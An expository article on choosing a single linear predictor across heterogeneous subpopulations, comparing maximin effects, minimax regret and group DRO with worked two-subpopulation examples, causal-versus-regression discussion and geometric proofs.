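# Maximin Effects, Minimax Regret and Causal Interventions in Linear Models for Heterogeneous Data

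## Several subpopulations, one linear predictor

Maximin effects and minimax regret are two criteria for choosing one linear prediction rule when the data come from several subpopulations. A subpopulation is a part of the data, or of the world, with its own joint distribution of the variables, such as the patients of one hospital or the trading days of one year. The relationship between symptoms and outcome may differ from hospital to hospital, so a rule that predicts well on average can predict badly in one of them. A worst-case rule gives up some average accuracy to predict better in the subpopulation where it does worst.

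Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) introduced maximin effects in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* for large datasets that no single regression model fits. They pointed out that size alone is not the statistical difficulty, because if all observations followed one model, an analyst could keep a few tens of thousands at random and discard the rest. But large datasets tend to mix sources and periods, and Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) warned in *Magging* that ignoring this can lead to very poor predictions and completely wrong interpretations of the coefficients.

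### Linear prediction within one subpopulation

Write $Y$ for the response, the number to predict, and $X$ for the vector of covariates, the measurements available for predicting it. A linear predictor with coefficient vector $\beta$ predicts $X^\top\beta$, a weighted sum of the covariates. All variables here have mean zero, which an analyst can arrange by subtracting averages. The risk of $\beta$ in subpopulation $k$ is its expected squared prediction error there:

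$$R_k(\beta)=E_k\big[(Y-X^\top\beta)^2\big].$$

The subpopulation coefficients $\beta_k$ are the vector with the lowest risk in subpopulation $k$. They equal $\beta_k=\Sigma^{-1}E_k[XY]$, where $\Sigma=E[XX^\top]$ is the Gram matrix of the covariates. For centred covariates, this is their covariance matrix. If it differs between subpopulations, we write it as $\Sigma_k$.

None of this requires the true relationship to be a straight line. As *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) explains, the residual $Y-X^\top\beta_k$ is uncorrelated with every covariate even when the truth is curved. That is enough to split the risk into two parts. The error of any other vector $\beta$ is the residual plus $X^\top(\beta_k-\beta)$, and when we square this sum and average, the cross term vanishes:

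$$R_k(\beta)=(\beta-\beta_k)^\top\Sigma_k(\beta-\beta_k)+\sigma_k^2.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance, the error that remains under the best linear predictor. The other term is the average squared gap between the predictions from $\beta$ and those from $\beta_k$, so the Gram matrix determines how far apart two coefficient vectors are for prediction. With uncorrelated covariates of unit variance, this term is the ordinary squared distance between the vectors. With two unit-variance covariates whose correlation is 0.9, it is 3.8 if both coefficients are off by one unit in the same direction, but only 0.2 if they are off in opposite directions, because the errors then nearly cancel.

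The explained variance in subpopulation $k$ is $E_k[Y^2]-R_k(\beta)$, the risk of always predicting zero minus the risk of the predictor. A negative value means that the predictor does worse than always predicting zero in that subpopulation.

### Why use only one predictor?

If we know which subpopulation a new case belongs to, and have enough data from it, we can use $\beta_k$. Often, however, the label is missing when we need a prediction, or the case comes from a new subpopulation. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of using data from ten countries to build a predictor for all other countries, and using economic records up to today to build one for future scenarios. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, study the same problem using the term "environments" for subpopulations, experimental conditions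 and time periods.

Even when the subpopulations are familiar, their proportions in future data may also be unknown. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, work with kidney transplant records from hundreds of centres, which may not contribute future patients in the same proportions as in the past.

Simplicity is another reason to use a single predictor. Some models let coefficients change gradually over time or assume that each observation belongs to a hidden class. Meinshausen and Bühlmann objected that these models require heavy computation on large datasets, do not always succeed, and often return more information than the user wants, which may be just one model that works tolerably everywhere.

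### Pooled least squares and a small example

The standard way to get one predictor is pooled least squares: put all the data together, forget the subpopulations and minimise the average squared error. If subpopulation $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of a large sample, the result, as Mo and colleagues write it, is

$$\beta_{\text{pool}}=\Big(\sum_k\pi_k\Sigma_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k\pi_k\Sigma_k\beta_k.$$

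When all the Gram matrices are equal, this reduces to $\sum_k\pi_k\beta_k$, an average of the subpopulation coefficients with the sample shares as weights.

A small example will serve from here on. There are two uncorrelated covariates, each with variance 1, and two subpopulations with coefficients $\beta_1=(1,3)$ and $\beta_2=(1,-1)$. The first covariate has the same coefficient in both, while the second has coefficients of opposite sign. The noise variance is 1 in subpopulation 1 and 5 in subpopulation 2. The data contain three observations from subpopulation 1 for every one from subpopulation 2, so pooled least squares gives

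$$\tfrac34(1,3)+\tfrac14(1,-1)=(1,2).$$

In subpopulation 1 this vector is one unit away from the best one, and its risk is $1+1=2$. In subpopulation 2 it is three units away, and its risk is $9+5=14$. Always predicting zero has a risk of 11 in subpopulation 1 and 7 in subpopulation 2.

| Coefficients | Risk in subpopulation 1 | Risk in subpopulation 2 | Explained variance in 1 | Explained variance in 2 |
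|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), best in 1 | 1 | 21 | 10 | −14 |
| (1, −1), best in 2 | 17 | 5 | −6 | 2 |
| (1, 2), pooled | 2 | 14 | 9 | −7 |
| (0, 0), always zero | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In subpopulation 2, the pooled predictor has twice the error of always predicting zero, and its predictions correlate negatively with the response. An analyst who looked only at the pooled data would not notice this, because the average risk is 5, compared with 10 for predicting zero, so the fit appears to explain half the variance. More data of the same kind would not help, since (1, 2) is the pooled solution even with an infinite sample.

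In this example, a change in the mix of subpopulations can make the pooled predictor worse on average than predicting zero. If subpopulation 2 makes up a share $w$ of future cases, the average risk is $2+12w$ for the pooled predictor and $11-4w$ for predicting zero, so the pooled predictor is worse once $w$ exceeds 9/16.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found a milder version of this in financial data. They predicted the next minute's return on the Euro–Dollar exchange rate from 60 covariates, the previous five minutes of returns on twelve futures contracts, with more than half a million training observations. The pooled fit worked very well at the start of the training period, then got worse, and did much worse on the test data. A maximin fit, for which they split the training data into three equal blocks of time, performed more evenly and did better on the test data. This is a single series, and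 they called the choice of three blocks rather arbitrary, so the example illustrates the problem more than it shows how common it is.

### Deciding by the worst case

No coefficient vector, whether in the table or outside it, is best in both subpopulations. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, describe the general difficulty with two actions and two possible states of the world. If action A has the smaller loss in one state and action B in the other, and the true state is unknown, then minimising the loss is logically impossible, and one can only look for a reasonable way to choose. In the regression problem, the action is a coefficient vector, the state is a subpopulation and the loss is the risk.

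Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, had already defined minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. He returned to them in 1945 in a paper whose title names the idea, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. A minimax choice makes the largest loss over all states as small as possible. For coefficient vectors this means solving

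$$\min_\beta\max_k R_k(\beta).$$

Wald also studied an alternative, which is to assign probabilities to the states and minimise the average loss. Pooled least squares does this, but its probabilities are whatever shares the subpopulations happen to have in the sample, rather than ones anyone has thought through.

The other classical criterion comes from a review of Wald's 1950 book. There Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, suggested judging an action in each state against the best action for that same state. The difference is the regret. The regret of the pooled predictor in subpopulation 2 is $14-5=9$, since even the best linear predictor has a risk of 5 there. Minimax regret then solves

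$$\min_\beta\max_k\Big[R_k(\beta)-\min_b R_k(b)\Big].$$

People sometimes confuse the two criteria, but they lead to the same choice only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes. Regression has three candidates. The maximin effect maximises the smallest explained variance, the minimax-regret predictor minimises the largest regret, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies Wald's criterion to the risk itself.

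### Convex hulls

Much of the theory is easiest to follow geometrically. If each subpopulation's coefficient vector $\beta_k$ is a pin on a board, then a rubber band stretched around all the pins, together with everything inside it, forms their convex hull. Algebraically, the hull is the set of all weighted averages $\sum_k w_k\beta_k$ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

With two subpopulations, the convex hull of the coefficient vectors is the segment between them. In the example, it runs from $\beta_2 = (1, -1)$ to $\beta_1 = (1, 3)$, and the pooled solution $(1, 2)$ lies three quarters of the way along it. Every other point on the segment is the pooled solution for a different mix of the two subpopulations, because both have the same Gram matrix. If the Gram matrices differ, the weights in the pooled formula are matrices, and the pooled solution can fall outside the hull.

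One can also take the convex hull of the distributions themselves, which is the set of all mixtures of the subpopulations. This is easily confused with the convex hull of the coefficient vectors, but the two are different. An equal mixture of the two subpopulations has least-squares coefficients (1, 1) and a residual variance of 7. A new subpopulation with coefficients (1, 1) and a noise variance of 1 has coefficients in the hull of the coefficient vectors, but no mixture of the original two could produce it.

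### Known and latent subpopulations

Subpopulations are known if every observation in the data carries a label saying which one it belongs to, such as a hospital or a country. They are latent if it does not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann covered both cases with a model in which each observation $i$ has a coefficient vector of its own:

$$Y_i=X_i^\top B_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where the $B_i$ come from some unknown distribution. With known subpopulations, $B_i$ is constant within each label. It may instead change smoothly over time, so that no true groups exist but neighbouring observations resemble each other, and blocks of consecutive observations can stand in for groups. Or there may be groups and no clue at all as to who belongs where.

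One example in the paper has no groups. The coefficients are $(1,\eta)$, with $\eta$ uniformly distributed between −4 and 6, and the two covariates are independent with unit variance. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1). Its explained variance for an observation with a given $\eta$ is $2\eta$, which is negative for 40% of observations.

Pooled least squares gives the same answer with or without subpopulation labels. The worst-case criteria depend on the largest risk across subpopulations, but when the subpopulations are latent, there is no direct way to compute the risk in each one.

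### Regression coefficients and causal coefficients

So far a coefficient has only been a weight in a prediction. It need not measure how the response would change if someone changed the covariate. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, states that regression coefficients are statistical quantities, not causal parameters, and that the two coincide only under conditions on how the variables influence one another.

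A structural equation describes how nature generates a variable from its direct causes and some noise. In a linear model the equation for the response has the form

$$Y=\sum_{j\in\text{causes}}\gamma_jX_j+\varepsilon,$$

and the $\gamma_j$ are the causal coefficients. A covariate that is not a direct cause has causal coefficient zero. An intervention changes how nature, or an experimenter, generates some of the variables and leaves the equations of the others in place. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, distinguish interventions that fix a variable at a chosen value from gentler ones that only rescale or shift its noise.

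Suppose the response is a room's temperature and the only covariate is a thermometer reading. Let the temperature have variance 1, and let the reading equal the temperature plus an independent error of variance 1. The least-squares coefficient is then 1/2, but the causal coefficient is zero because changing the reading does not change the room's temperature. Replacing the thermometer with a less precise one, whose error variance is 3, is an intervention on the reading alone, yet it lowers the least-squares coefficient to 1/4. Interventions can therefore create subpopulations with different $\beta_k$ even when the causal coefficients stay the same.

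The regression coefficient also generally differs from the causal one when a hidden common cause drives both covariate and response, even if the covariate is a cause of the response rather than an effect of it. The hidden cause makes the error terms of their structural equations correlated. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) makes this point for a pair of linear equations.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished prediction from intervention in 1943, in a passage that Manski (2019) quotes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. An economist may, like an astronomer, be unable to interfere and only hope that a system that fitted the past will fit the future. Or he may plan to change part of the economy, and then he needs to know which elements of the old system will stay the same. In the two-subpopulation example, the first covariate has a coefficient of 1 in both subpopulations.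 This is consistent with a stable causal effect but does not establish one, since a later intervention could still change the coefficient. Bühlmann showed that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case risk for a suitable class of interventions, so whether the worst-case optimal predictor is causal depends on which interventions are considered.

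## Choosing between risk, explained variance and regret

Group DRO, the maximin effect and the minimax-regret predictor all minimise the largest loss over subpopulations, but they define the loss differently. In the two-subpopulation example, this difference alone produces three different predictors.

### One problem with three baselines

Write $\|v\|_{\Sigma}^2=v^\top\Sigma v$ for the squared length of a vector $v$ as measured by a Gram matrix $\Sigma$. Group DRO works with the risk itself, so it solves

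$$\min_\beta\max_k\Big\{\|\beta-\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2+\sigma_k^2\Big\}.$$

The maximin effect compares this risk with that of always predicting zero. Putting $\beta=0$ into the risk formula gives $\|\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2+\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the response in subpopulation $k$. Its first term is the signal, the part of the variance that the best linear predictor explains, and its second term is the noise. When we subtract this variance from the risk, the noise cancels. Maximising the smallest explained variance is therefore the same as solving

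$$\min_\beta\max_k\Big\{\|\beta-\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2-\|\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2\Big\}.$$

For regret we subtract only the noise variance and solve

$$\min_\beta\max_k\|\beta-\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2.$$

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write such problems in one form,

$$\min_\beta\max_k\big\{R_k(\beta)-r_k\big\},$$

where $r_k$ is a baseline for subpopulation $k$. Setting every baseline to zero gives group DRO, and setting it to the response variance gives the maximin effect. The noise variance gives minimax regret. A larger baseline works as an allowance, because the risk in that subpopulation can then be higher before it becomes the worst case. Adding the same constant to every baseline leaves the solution where it was, so only the differences between baselines matter.

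In the example, the solution has a first coefficient of 1 whatever the baselines, since both subpopulations have that coefficient and any other value raises both risks equally. Call the second coefficient $t$. As $t$ moves from −1 to 3, the risk falls in subpopulation 1 and rises in subpopulation 2, so the largest loss is smallest where the two losses meet:

$$(t-3)^2+1-r_1=(t+1)^2+5-r_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac12+\frac{r_2-r_1}{8}.$$

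If the formula gives a value outside the range from −1 to 3, the solution is the nearer endpoint. With zero baselines, $t=0.5$. Using the response variances, 11 and 7, as baselines gives $t=0$, and using the noise variances, 1 and 5, gives $t=1$.

| Predictor | Coefficients | Largest risk | Smallest explained variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin effect | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
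| Group DRO | (1, 0.5) | 7.25 | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| Minimax regret | (1, 1) | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| Pooled | (1, 2) | 14 | −7 | 9 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 11 | 0 | 10 |

Each worst-case predictor is by definition the best in its own column, and the pooled predictor is the best in none. But the pooled predictor has the lowest average risk in the sample's three-to-one mix, at 5, compared with 6 for minimax regret, 7.25 for group DRO and 9 for the maximin effect.

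The worst-case predictors also differ considerably from one another. Moving from the maximin effect to minimax regret cuts the risk in subpopulation 1 from 10 to 5, but raises it in subpopulation 2 from 6 to 9. The choice can also be seen as one of how to weight the subpopulations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that a worst-case solution of this form solves the first-order conditions for some weighted average of the risks. In the example, the weight on subpopulation 1 is 1/4 for the maximin effect, 3/8 for group DRO and 1/2 for minimax regret, compared with 3/4 in the pooled fit.

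### Two meanings of regret

Papers use the word "regret" for different criteria. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the maximin effect a minimax-regret solution because they measure regret against always predicting zero. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) follows Savage's definition and measures regret against the best predictor for each distribution. Mo and colleagues do the same for each subpopulation.

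The 2015 paper contains both criteria. Alongside the maximin effect, Meinshausen and Bühlmann define a "pred-maximin" vector, which minimises the largest prediction error after removing the noise. They also call this a minimax-regret solution, and Mo and colleagues use the term in exactly this sense.

The maximin effect also has several names. Mo and colleagues use the term maximin explained variance. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) calls explained variance the reward. Freni and colleagues minimise the largest negative reward, which is equivalent to maximising the smallest reward.

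### When the criteria agree

Two criteria have the same solution whenever their baselines differ by the same amount in every subpopulation. This gives three conditions:

- Group DRO and minimax regret coincide if the noise variances $\sigma_k^2$ are equal.
- The maximin effect and minimax regret coincide if the signals $\|\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2$ are equal.
- Group DRO and the maximin effect coincide if the response variances $\|\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2+\sigma_k^2$ are equal.

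If any two of these hold, so does the third, and all the criteria agree. They also agree when there is only one subpopulation, in which case the solution is ordinary least squares.

In the example, lowering the noise variance in subpopulation 2 from 5 to 1 moves the group DRO predictor from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1), matching minimax regret. Raising it to 9 instead makes both response variances 11 and moves group DRO to (1, 0), matching the maximin effect. The minimax regret and maximin predictors do not change in either case. They agree only if we change the signal, for instance by giving the second covariate coefficients of 3 and −3 in the two subpopulations, which makes both predictors (1, 0).

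The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a subpopulation's loss at the solution is strictly below the maximum, its baseline can change somewhat without changing the solution.

The disagreement between risk and explained variance also disappears if we measure both as shares of the response variance, since the unexplained and explained shares sum to one. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, prove the corresponding result for principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few directions. They point out that shares are less sensitive to differences in total variance, but that the losses no longer have common units. In the regression example, maximising the smallest explained share gives roughly (1, 0.06), which explains about 12.5% of the variance in each subpopulation. This is close to the maximin effect, but the two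 could be far apart if the response variances were very different.

Regret needs no such adjustment to be consistent. A predictor's explained variance falls short of the best in subpopulation $k$ by $\|\beta-\beta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}^2$, so regret is the same whether we start from risk or from explained variance. Fries and colleagues prove this equivalence for principal components as well.

### Group DRO and noisy subpopulations

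Group DRO is a natural choice when the whole error matters, whatever its cause. For example, a power grid operator must hold reserves against the entire forecast error, including the part no forecaster could have avoided, so regions with less predictable demand deserve more attention.

The main objection is that one noisy subpopulation can decide the result. For two subpopulations with the same Gram matrix, the group DRO solution is a weighted average of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, with the weight

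$$w_1=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2\|\beta_1-\beta_2\|_\Sigma^2}$$

on $\beta_1$, cut off at 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues derive this formula, although their printed version lacks the 2 in the last denominator. More noise in a subpopulation pulls the solution towards its coefficients, even though no choice of coefficients can reduce that noise.

With enough noise, the other subpopulations lose all influence. Suppose that we use $\beta_k$ for everyone. The risk in subpopulation $k$ is then $\sigma_k^2$, which is as low as it can go. If the risk everywhere else is no higher than this, no other vector can lower the maximum. Mo and colleagues state the condition as

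$$\sigma_k^2\ge\max_{l\ne k}\Big\{\|\beta_k-\beta_l\|_{\Sigma_l}^2+\sigma_l^2\Big\}.$$

In the example, subpopulation 2 alone determines the Group DRO predictor once its noise variance reaches $16+1=17$. At that variance, Group DRO selects (1, −1) and has a risk of 17 in both subpopulations. The minimax-regret predictor stays at (1, 1) and has risks of 5 and 21. Compared with minimax regret, Group DRO lowers the error in subpopulation 2 by about a fifth but more than triples it in subpopulation 1, where always predicting zero would give a risk of only 11.

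Agarwal and Zhang give an even simpler case, with no covariates. The response is 0 or 1, its probability $\mu$ of being 1 can be anything from 1/2 to 1, and the predictor is a single number $f$. The risk is $(f-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$, and the noise $\mu(1-\mu)$ is greatest at $\mu=1/2$. Minimising the largest risk gives $f=1/2$, the best prediction for the noisiest distribution. Its risk is 1/4 for every $\mu$, even at $\mu=1$, where predicting 1 would have zero risk. Minimising the largest regret gives $f=3/4$, which reduces the largest regret from 1/4 to 1/16 and raises the largest risk only from 1/4 to 5/16.

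This behaviour can be defended as the purpose of group DRO. If an error of 21 is intolerable and an error of 17 is just acceptable, then (1, −1) is the right choice, because the total error matters to the people affected even if most of it was unavoidable. This defence is much weaker if the noise comes from measurement. If one hospital records the response with a crude instrument, its measured risk is high even when the predictions are close to the patients' true values, and group DRO will favour the hospital with the worst instrument. It is therefore useful to estimate the noise and have some idea of where it comes from before choosing this criterion.

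### The maximin effect and the zero baseline

The maximin effect suits cases where a predictor must not do worse than having no predictor. Always predicting zero is one of the available choices, so the maximin effect's worst-case explained variance cannot be negative. In the example, it is the only one of the four fitted predictors that beats zero in both subpopulations. Meinshausen and Bühlmann find the zero baseline appealing in practice because of this guarantee against doing worse than zero. In their exchange-rate data, predicting zero means expecting no change in the next minute, which is a sensible default without a reliable forecast.

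Another advantage of the maximin effect is that it tends to keep what the subpopulations share. Wang and colleagues describe a setting in which one component of the prediction function is the same in every subpopulation and another varies around zero. The maximin solution keeps the shared component and removes the other, as in the example, where it keeps the coefficient of 1 on the first covariate and sets the coefficient on the second to zero. But this removal depends on the second coefficients having opposite signs. If they were 1 and 3, the maximin effect would be (1, 1), so the maximin effect does not remove all variation between subpopulations.

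This protection can also shrink the maximin effect to zero, leaving no basis for prediction. Suppose a third subpopulation has coefficients (0, 0), so its covariates carry no linear information about the response. The explained variance of any $\beta$ in that subpopulation is $-\|\beta\|_\Sigma^2$, which is negative unless $\beta$ is zero, so the maximin effect becomes (0, 0) regardless of the other subpopulations. The minimax regret solution stays at (1, 1), where the regret in the new subpopulation is only 2. Mo and colleagues therefore consider the maximin effect potentially uninformative. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero result as a warning that a standard regression analysis may mislead, because its predictions could correlate with the response in either direction. They are right that no better guarantee exists, but an analyst who must make predictions still needs another criterion.

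Mo and colleagues also object that the maximin effect is not regression equivariant, meaning that adding a known linear function $X^\top\delta$ to the response does not always add exactly $\delta$ to the solution. Suppose the second covariate is last year's value of the response. We can then predict this year's value directly, or predict the change and add last year's value back. For the change, the subpopulation coefficients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the maximin effect is (1, 0). Adding last year's value back gives (1, 1), but predicting directly gave (1, 0). Group DRO and minimax regret each give the same prediction either way.

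This dependence arises because the baseline prediction is zero, which means a level of zero when the response is a level and no change when the response is a change. The maximin effect therefore protects against doing worse than a different default in each case. An analyst who uses it should define the response so that zero is a sensible default prediction. Wang and colleagues extend their result to other fixed benchmark functions, which makes the choice of baseline explicit.

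It is tempting to use a stronger benchmark, such as the pooled predictor, and ask for the largest improvement on it in every subpopulation. Meinshausen and Bühlmann explain why this fails for any benchmark in the convex hull of the subpopulation coefficients. Take a common Gram matrix and a benchmark $b=\sum_k w_k\beta_k$, and move from $b$ to $b+u$. The reduction in risk in subpopulation $k$ is

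$$R_k(b)-R_k(b+u)=2u^\top\Sigma(\beta_k-b)-\|u\|_\Sigma^2.$$

If we average this with the weights $w_k$, the first term vanishes and $-\|u\|_\Sigma^2$ remains. Any move away from the benchmark therefore makes the predictor worse in at least one subpopulation. The benchmark itself has the best worst case, so the problem becomes trivial. With the pooled predictor (1, 2) as the benchmark, the solution is (1, 2).

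By the same algebra, the maximin effect is zero whenever zero lies in the hull. A benchmark outside the hull can still give a useful answer. In the example, last year's value, with coefficients (0, 1), lies outside the hull and led to (1, 1).

### Regret and avoidable error

Regret leaves out the unavoidable error, which makes it appealing for comparing places where outcomes are not equally hard to predict. A hospital should not dominate the fit just because its patients are hard to predict, or because even the best linear predictor explains very little there. Freni and colleagues observe that when the predictor class contains each subpopulation's true regression function, minimising the largest regret is the same as minimising the largest mean squared error on noiseless data.

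Mo and colleagues favour regret because the minimax-regret solution is regression equivariant and does not depend on the sample shares or the noise levels. Each of the other methods lacks one of these properties. Mo and colleagues also show that the minimax-regret solution equals the coefficients of a single subpopulation only if all subpopulations have the same coefficients.

But a small regret does not ensure a useful prediction. In the example, the minimax-regret predictor has an explained variance of −2 in subpopulation 2, so predicting zero would work better there. Mo and colleagues show that when subpopulations share a Gram matrix, the smallest explained variance under minimax regret falls short of the maximin value by at most the minimax regret. Here the shortfall is $1-(-2)=3$, and the minimax regret is 4. The bound is reassuring when the regret is small compared with the maximin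 explained variance, but here the regret is four times as large.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann worry instead about sensitivity to rare subpopulations with extreme coefficients. Suppose a third subpopulation, however rare, has coefficients (1, 11). The minimax regret solution moves from (1, 1) to (1, 5), halfway between the extremes, and its explained variance in subpopulation 2 drops from −2 to −34. The maximin effect stays at (1, 0), which has an explained variance of 1 in the new subpopulation too. In general, a new subpopulation either leaves the maximin effect unchanged or brings it closer to zero. Group DRO offers no protection here, and moves to about (1, 4.83) if the new subpopulation has a noise variance of 1.

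This is not a fault if the third subpopulation is real, because protecting its members requires a large move. If it consists of recording errors, the analyst should leave it out. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also allow restricting the worst case to a region that contains only a chosen fraction of the coefficient distribution, such as 95%, and the same restriction would work for regret. The guarantee then does not cover the remaining 5%.

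Agarwal and Zhang, who advocate regret, give an example against it themselves. There are three candidate predictors and two distributions:

| Candidate | Risk in distribution 1 | Risk in distribution 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly above 0.5 |

Minimax regret selects B, which is marginally better than C in distribution 1 and far worse in distribution 2. Minimising the largest risk selects C, which they consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret favours B because A sets a baseline of zero in distribution 1 that neither B nor C comes near. They add that overfitting could produce such cases in practice, since it can make the best predictors differ greatly between distributions. Linear regression is less prone to such abrupt choices because it also allows all the intermediate coefficient vectors.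 With two subpopulations that share a Gram matrix, the minimax-regret solution is the midpoint between their coefficients, where a tiny gain in one subpopulation brings an equally tiny loss in the other.

Regret is also less convenient when an analyst partly knows the future mix of subpopulations. Suppose subpopulation 1 will make up between 40% and 60% of future cases. The best coefficients for such mixtures range from (1, 0.6) to (1, 1.4). The maximin effect is (1, 0.6), and the minimax-regret predictor is (1, 1). If the analyst widens the range to between 25% and 75%, the maximin effect moves back to (1, 0), while the minimax-regret predictor stays at (1, 1).

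Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for certain regions around a prior guess at the mix. They count it against regret because they would expect the solution to depend on the degree of uncertainty. But staying in the middle is reasonable if the errors can go equally far in either direction. Their computational objection is harder to answer. For general convex restrictions on the mix, finding the minimax-regret solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently, whereas the maximin effect remains a convex quadratic problem. Both are practical to compute when the mix is unrestricted or when a finite list of extreme mixtures describes the restriction.

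## Where the maximin and minimax-regret solutions lie

When all subpopulations have the same Gram matrix $\Sigma$, we can locate both solutions geometrically. We assume from here on that $\Sigma$ is invertible. The maximin effect is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the subpopulation coefficients. The minimax-regret predictor is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the coefficients. Freni and colleagues prove that if the covariate distributions differ, the worst-case predictor need not be an average of the subpopulation predictors.

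### The point of the hull closest to zero

Write $\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\Sigma v$ for the inner product that goes with the length $\|v\|_\Sigma$. In a subpopulation with coefficients $b$, the explained variance of $\beta$ is

$$V_b(\beta)=2\langle\beta,b\rangle-\|\beta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

Let $H$ be the convex hull of the subpopulation coefficients, and let $\beta^*$ be the vector $b$ in $H$ with the smallest $\|b\|_\Sigma$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that $\beta^*$ is the maximin effect and that its worst-case explained variance is $\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$. Their proof first changes coordinates so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, but the argument also works without this step.

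The explained variance $V_b(\beta)$ is linear in $b$, so its value at an average of several coefficient vectors is the average of its values at those vectors, which cannot be below the smallest of them. The worst case over the hull is therefore the same as the worst case over the subpopulations, so we can let $b$ be any point of $H$.

Next, no predictor can guarantee more than $\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$. One of the points of $H$ is $\beta^*$ itself, and there any predictor $\beta$ has explained variance

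$$V_{\beta^*}(\beta)=\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2-\|\beta-\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2.$$

This reaches $\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$ only if $\beta=\beta^*$.

It remains to show that $\beta^*$ does guarantee this much. Take any $b$ in $H$ and move from $\beta^*$ a fraction $\nu$ of the way towards it. The hull contains the whole segment between them, and $\beta^*$ is the shortest vector in the hull, so the move cannot reduce the length:

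$$0\le\|\beta^*+\nu(b-\beta^*)\|_\Sigma^2-\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2=2\nu\langle\beta^*,b-\beta^*\rangle+\nu^2\|b-\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2.$$

Dividing by $\nu$ and letting $\nu$ go to zero gives $\langle\beta^*,b\rangle\ge\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$. Putting this into the formula for explained variance gives $V_b(\beta^*)\ge\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$ for every $b$ in the hull, which completes the proof.

In the running example, the hull is the vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 3). Its closest point to the origin, (1, 0), is the maximin effect. The squared length of this vector is 1, which equals the effect's explained variance in both subpopulations.

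The maximin effect $\beta^*$ satisfies $\langle\beta^*,b\rangle\ge\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$, where the left side is the covariance between its predictions and the response in a subpopulation with coefficients $b$. Unless $\beta^*$ is zero, its predictions therefore correlate positively with the response in every subpopulation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also use the inequality to describe the maximin effect as the predictor with the largest predictions, measured by their mean square, among those whose predictions do not correlate negatively with the signal they leave unexplained, $X^\top(b-\beta)$, in any subpopulation. It may explain too little in some subpopulations, but it does not overshoot in any. The vector (1, 1) fails the correlation condition in subpopulation 2, where it leaves the coefficients (0, −2) unexplained. Their inner product with (1, 1) is −2, so scaling the predictions down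 would improve them there.

Usually only a few subpopulations determine the maximin effect. Mo and colleagues show that the worst cases lie on a flat face of the hull, where the explained variance equals the guaranteed amount. With two covariates, this face is a corner or an edge, so one or two subpopulations are enough to determine a non-zero maximin effect, even if the data come from hundreds.

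### The centre of the smallest enclosing ellipsoid

Meinshausen and Bühlmann noted that the minimax-regret predictor has no equivalent closest-point description, because zero plays no special role in that criterion. Mo and colleagues found a different geometric description. The regret in subpopulation $k$ is the squared distance $\|\beta-\beta_k\|_\Sigma^2$. All regrets are at most $R$ exactly when the ellipsoid

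$$\{b:\|b-\beta\|_\Sigma^2\le R\}$$

contains every $\beta_k$. Minimising the largest regret therefore means finding the smallest such ellipsoid and taking its centre. The problem resembles placing a fire station so that the farthest house is as close as possible.

The Gram matrix fixes the shape of the ellipsoid, so only its centre and size can vary. For uncorrelated covariates with unit variance, it is a circle or sphere. For two unit-variance covariates with correlation 0.9, it is an ellipse about 4.4 times as long as it is wide. The long axis is the direction in which errors in the two coefficients nearly cancel.

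The centre $c$ always lies in the convex hull of the coefficient vectors on the ellipsoid's boundary. If it did not, we could move it closer to all of them at once and then shrink the ellipsoid. We can therefore write $c=\sum_kw_k\beta_k$, with positive weights only on boundary points, where the regret equals its largest value $R^*$. For any other predictor $\beta$, the weighted average of the regrets is

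$$\sum_kw_k\|\beta-\beta_k\|_\Sigma^2=\|\beta-c\|_\Sigma^2+R^*.$$

The largest regret is at least this average. Moving away from the centre therefore raises the largest regret by at least the squared length of the move, so the solution is unique.

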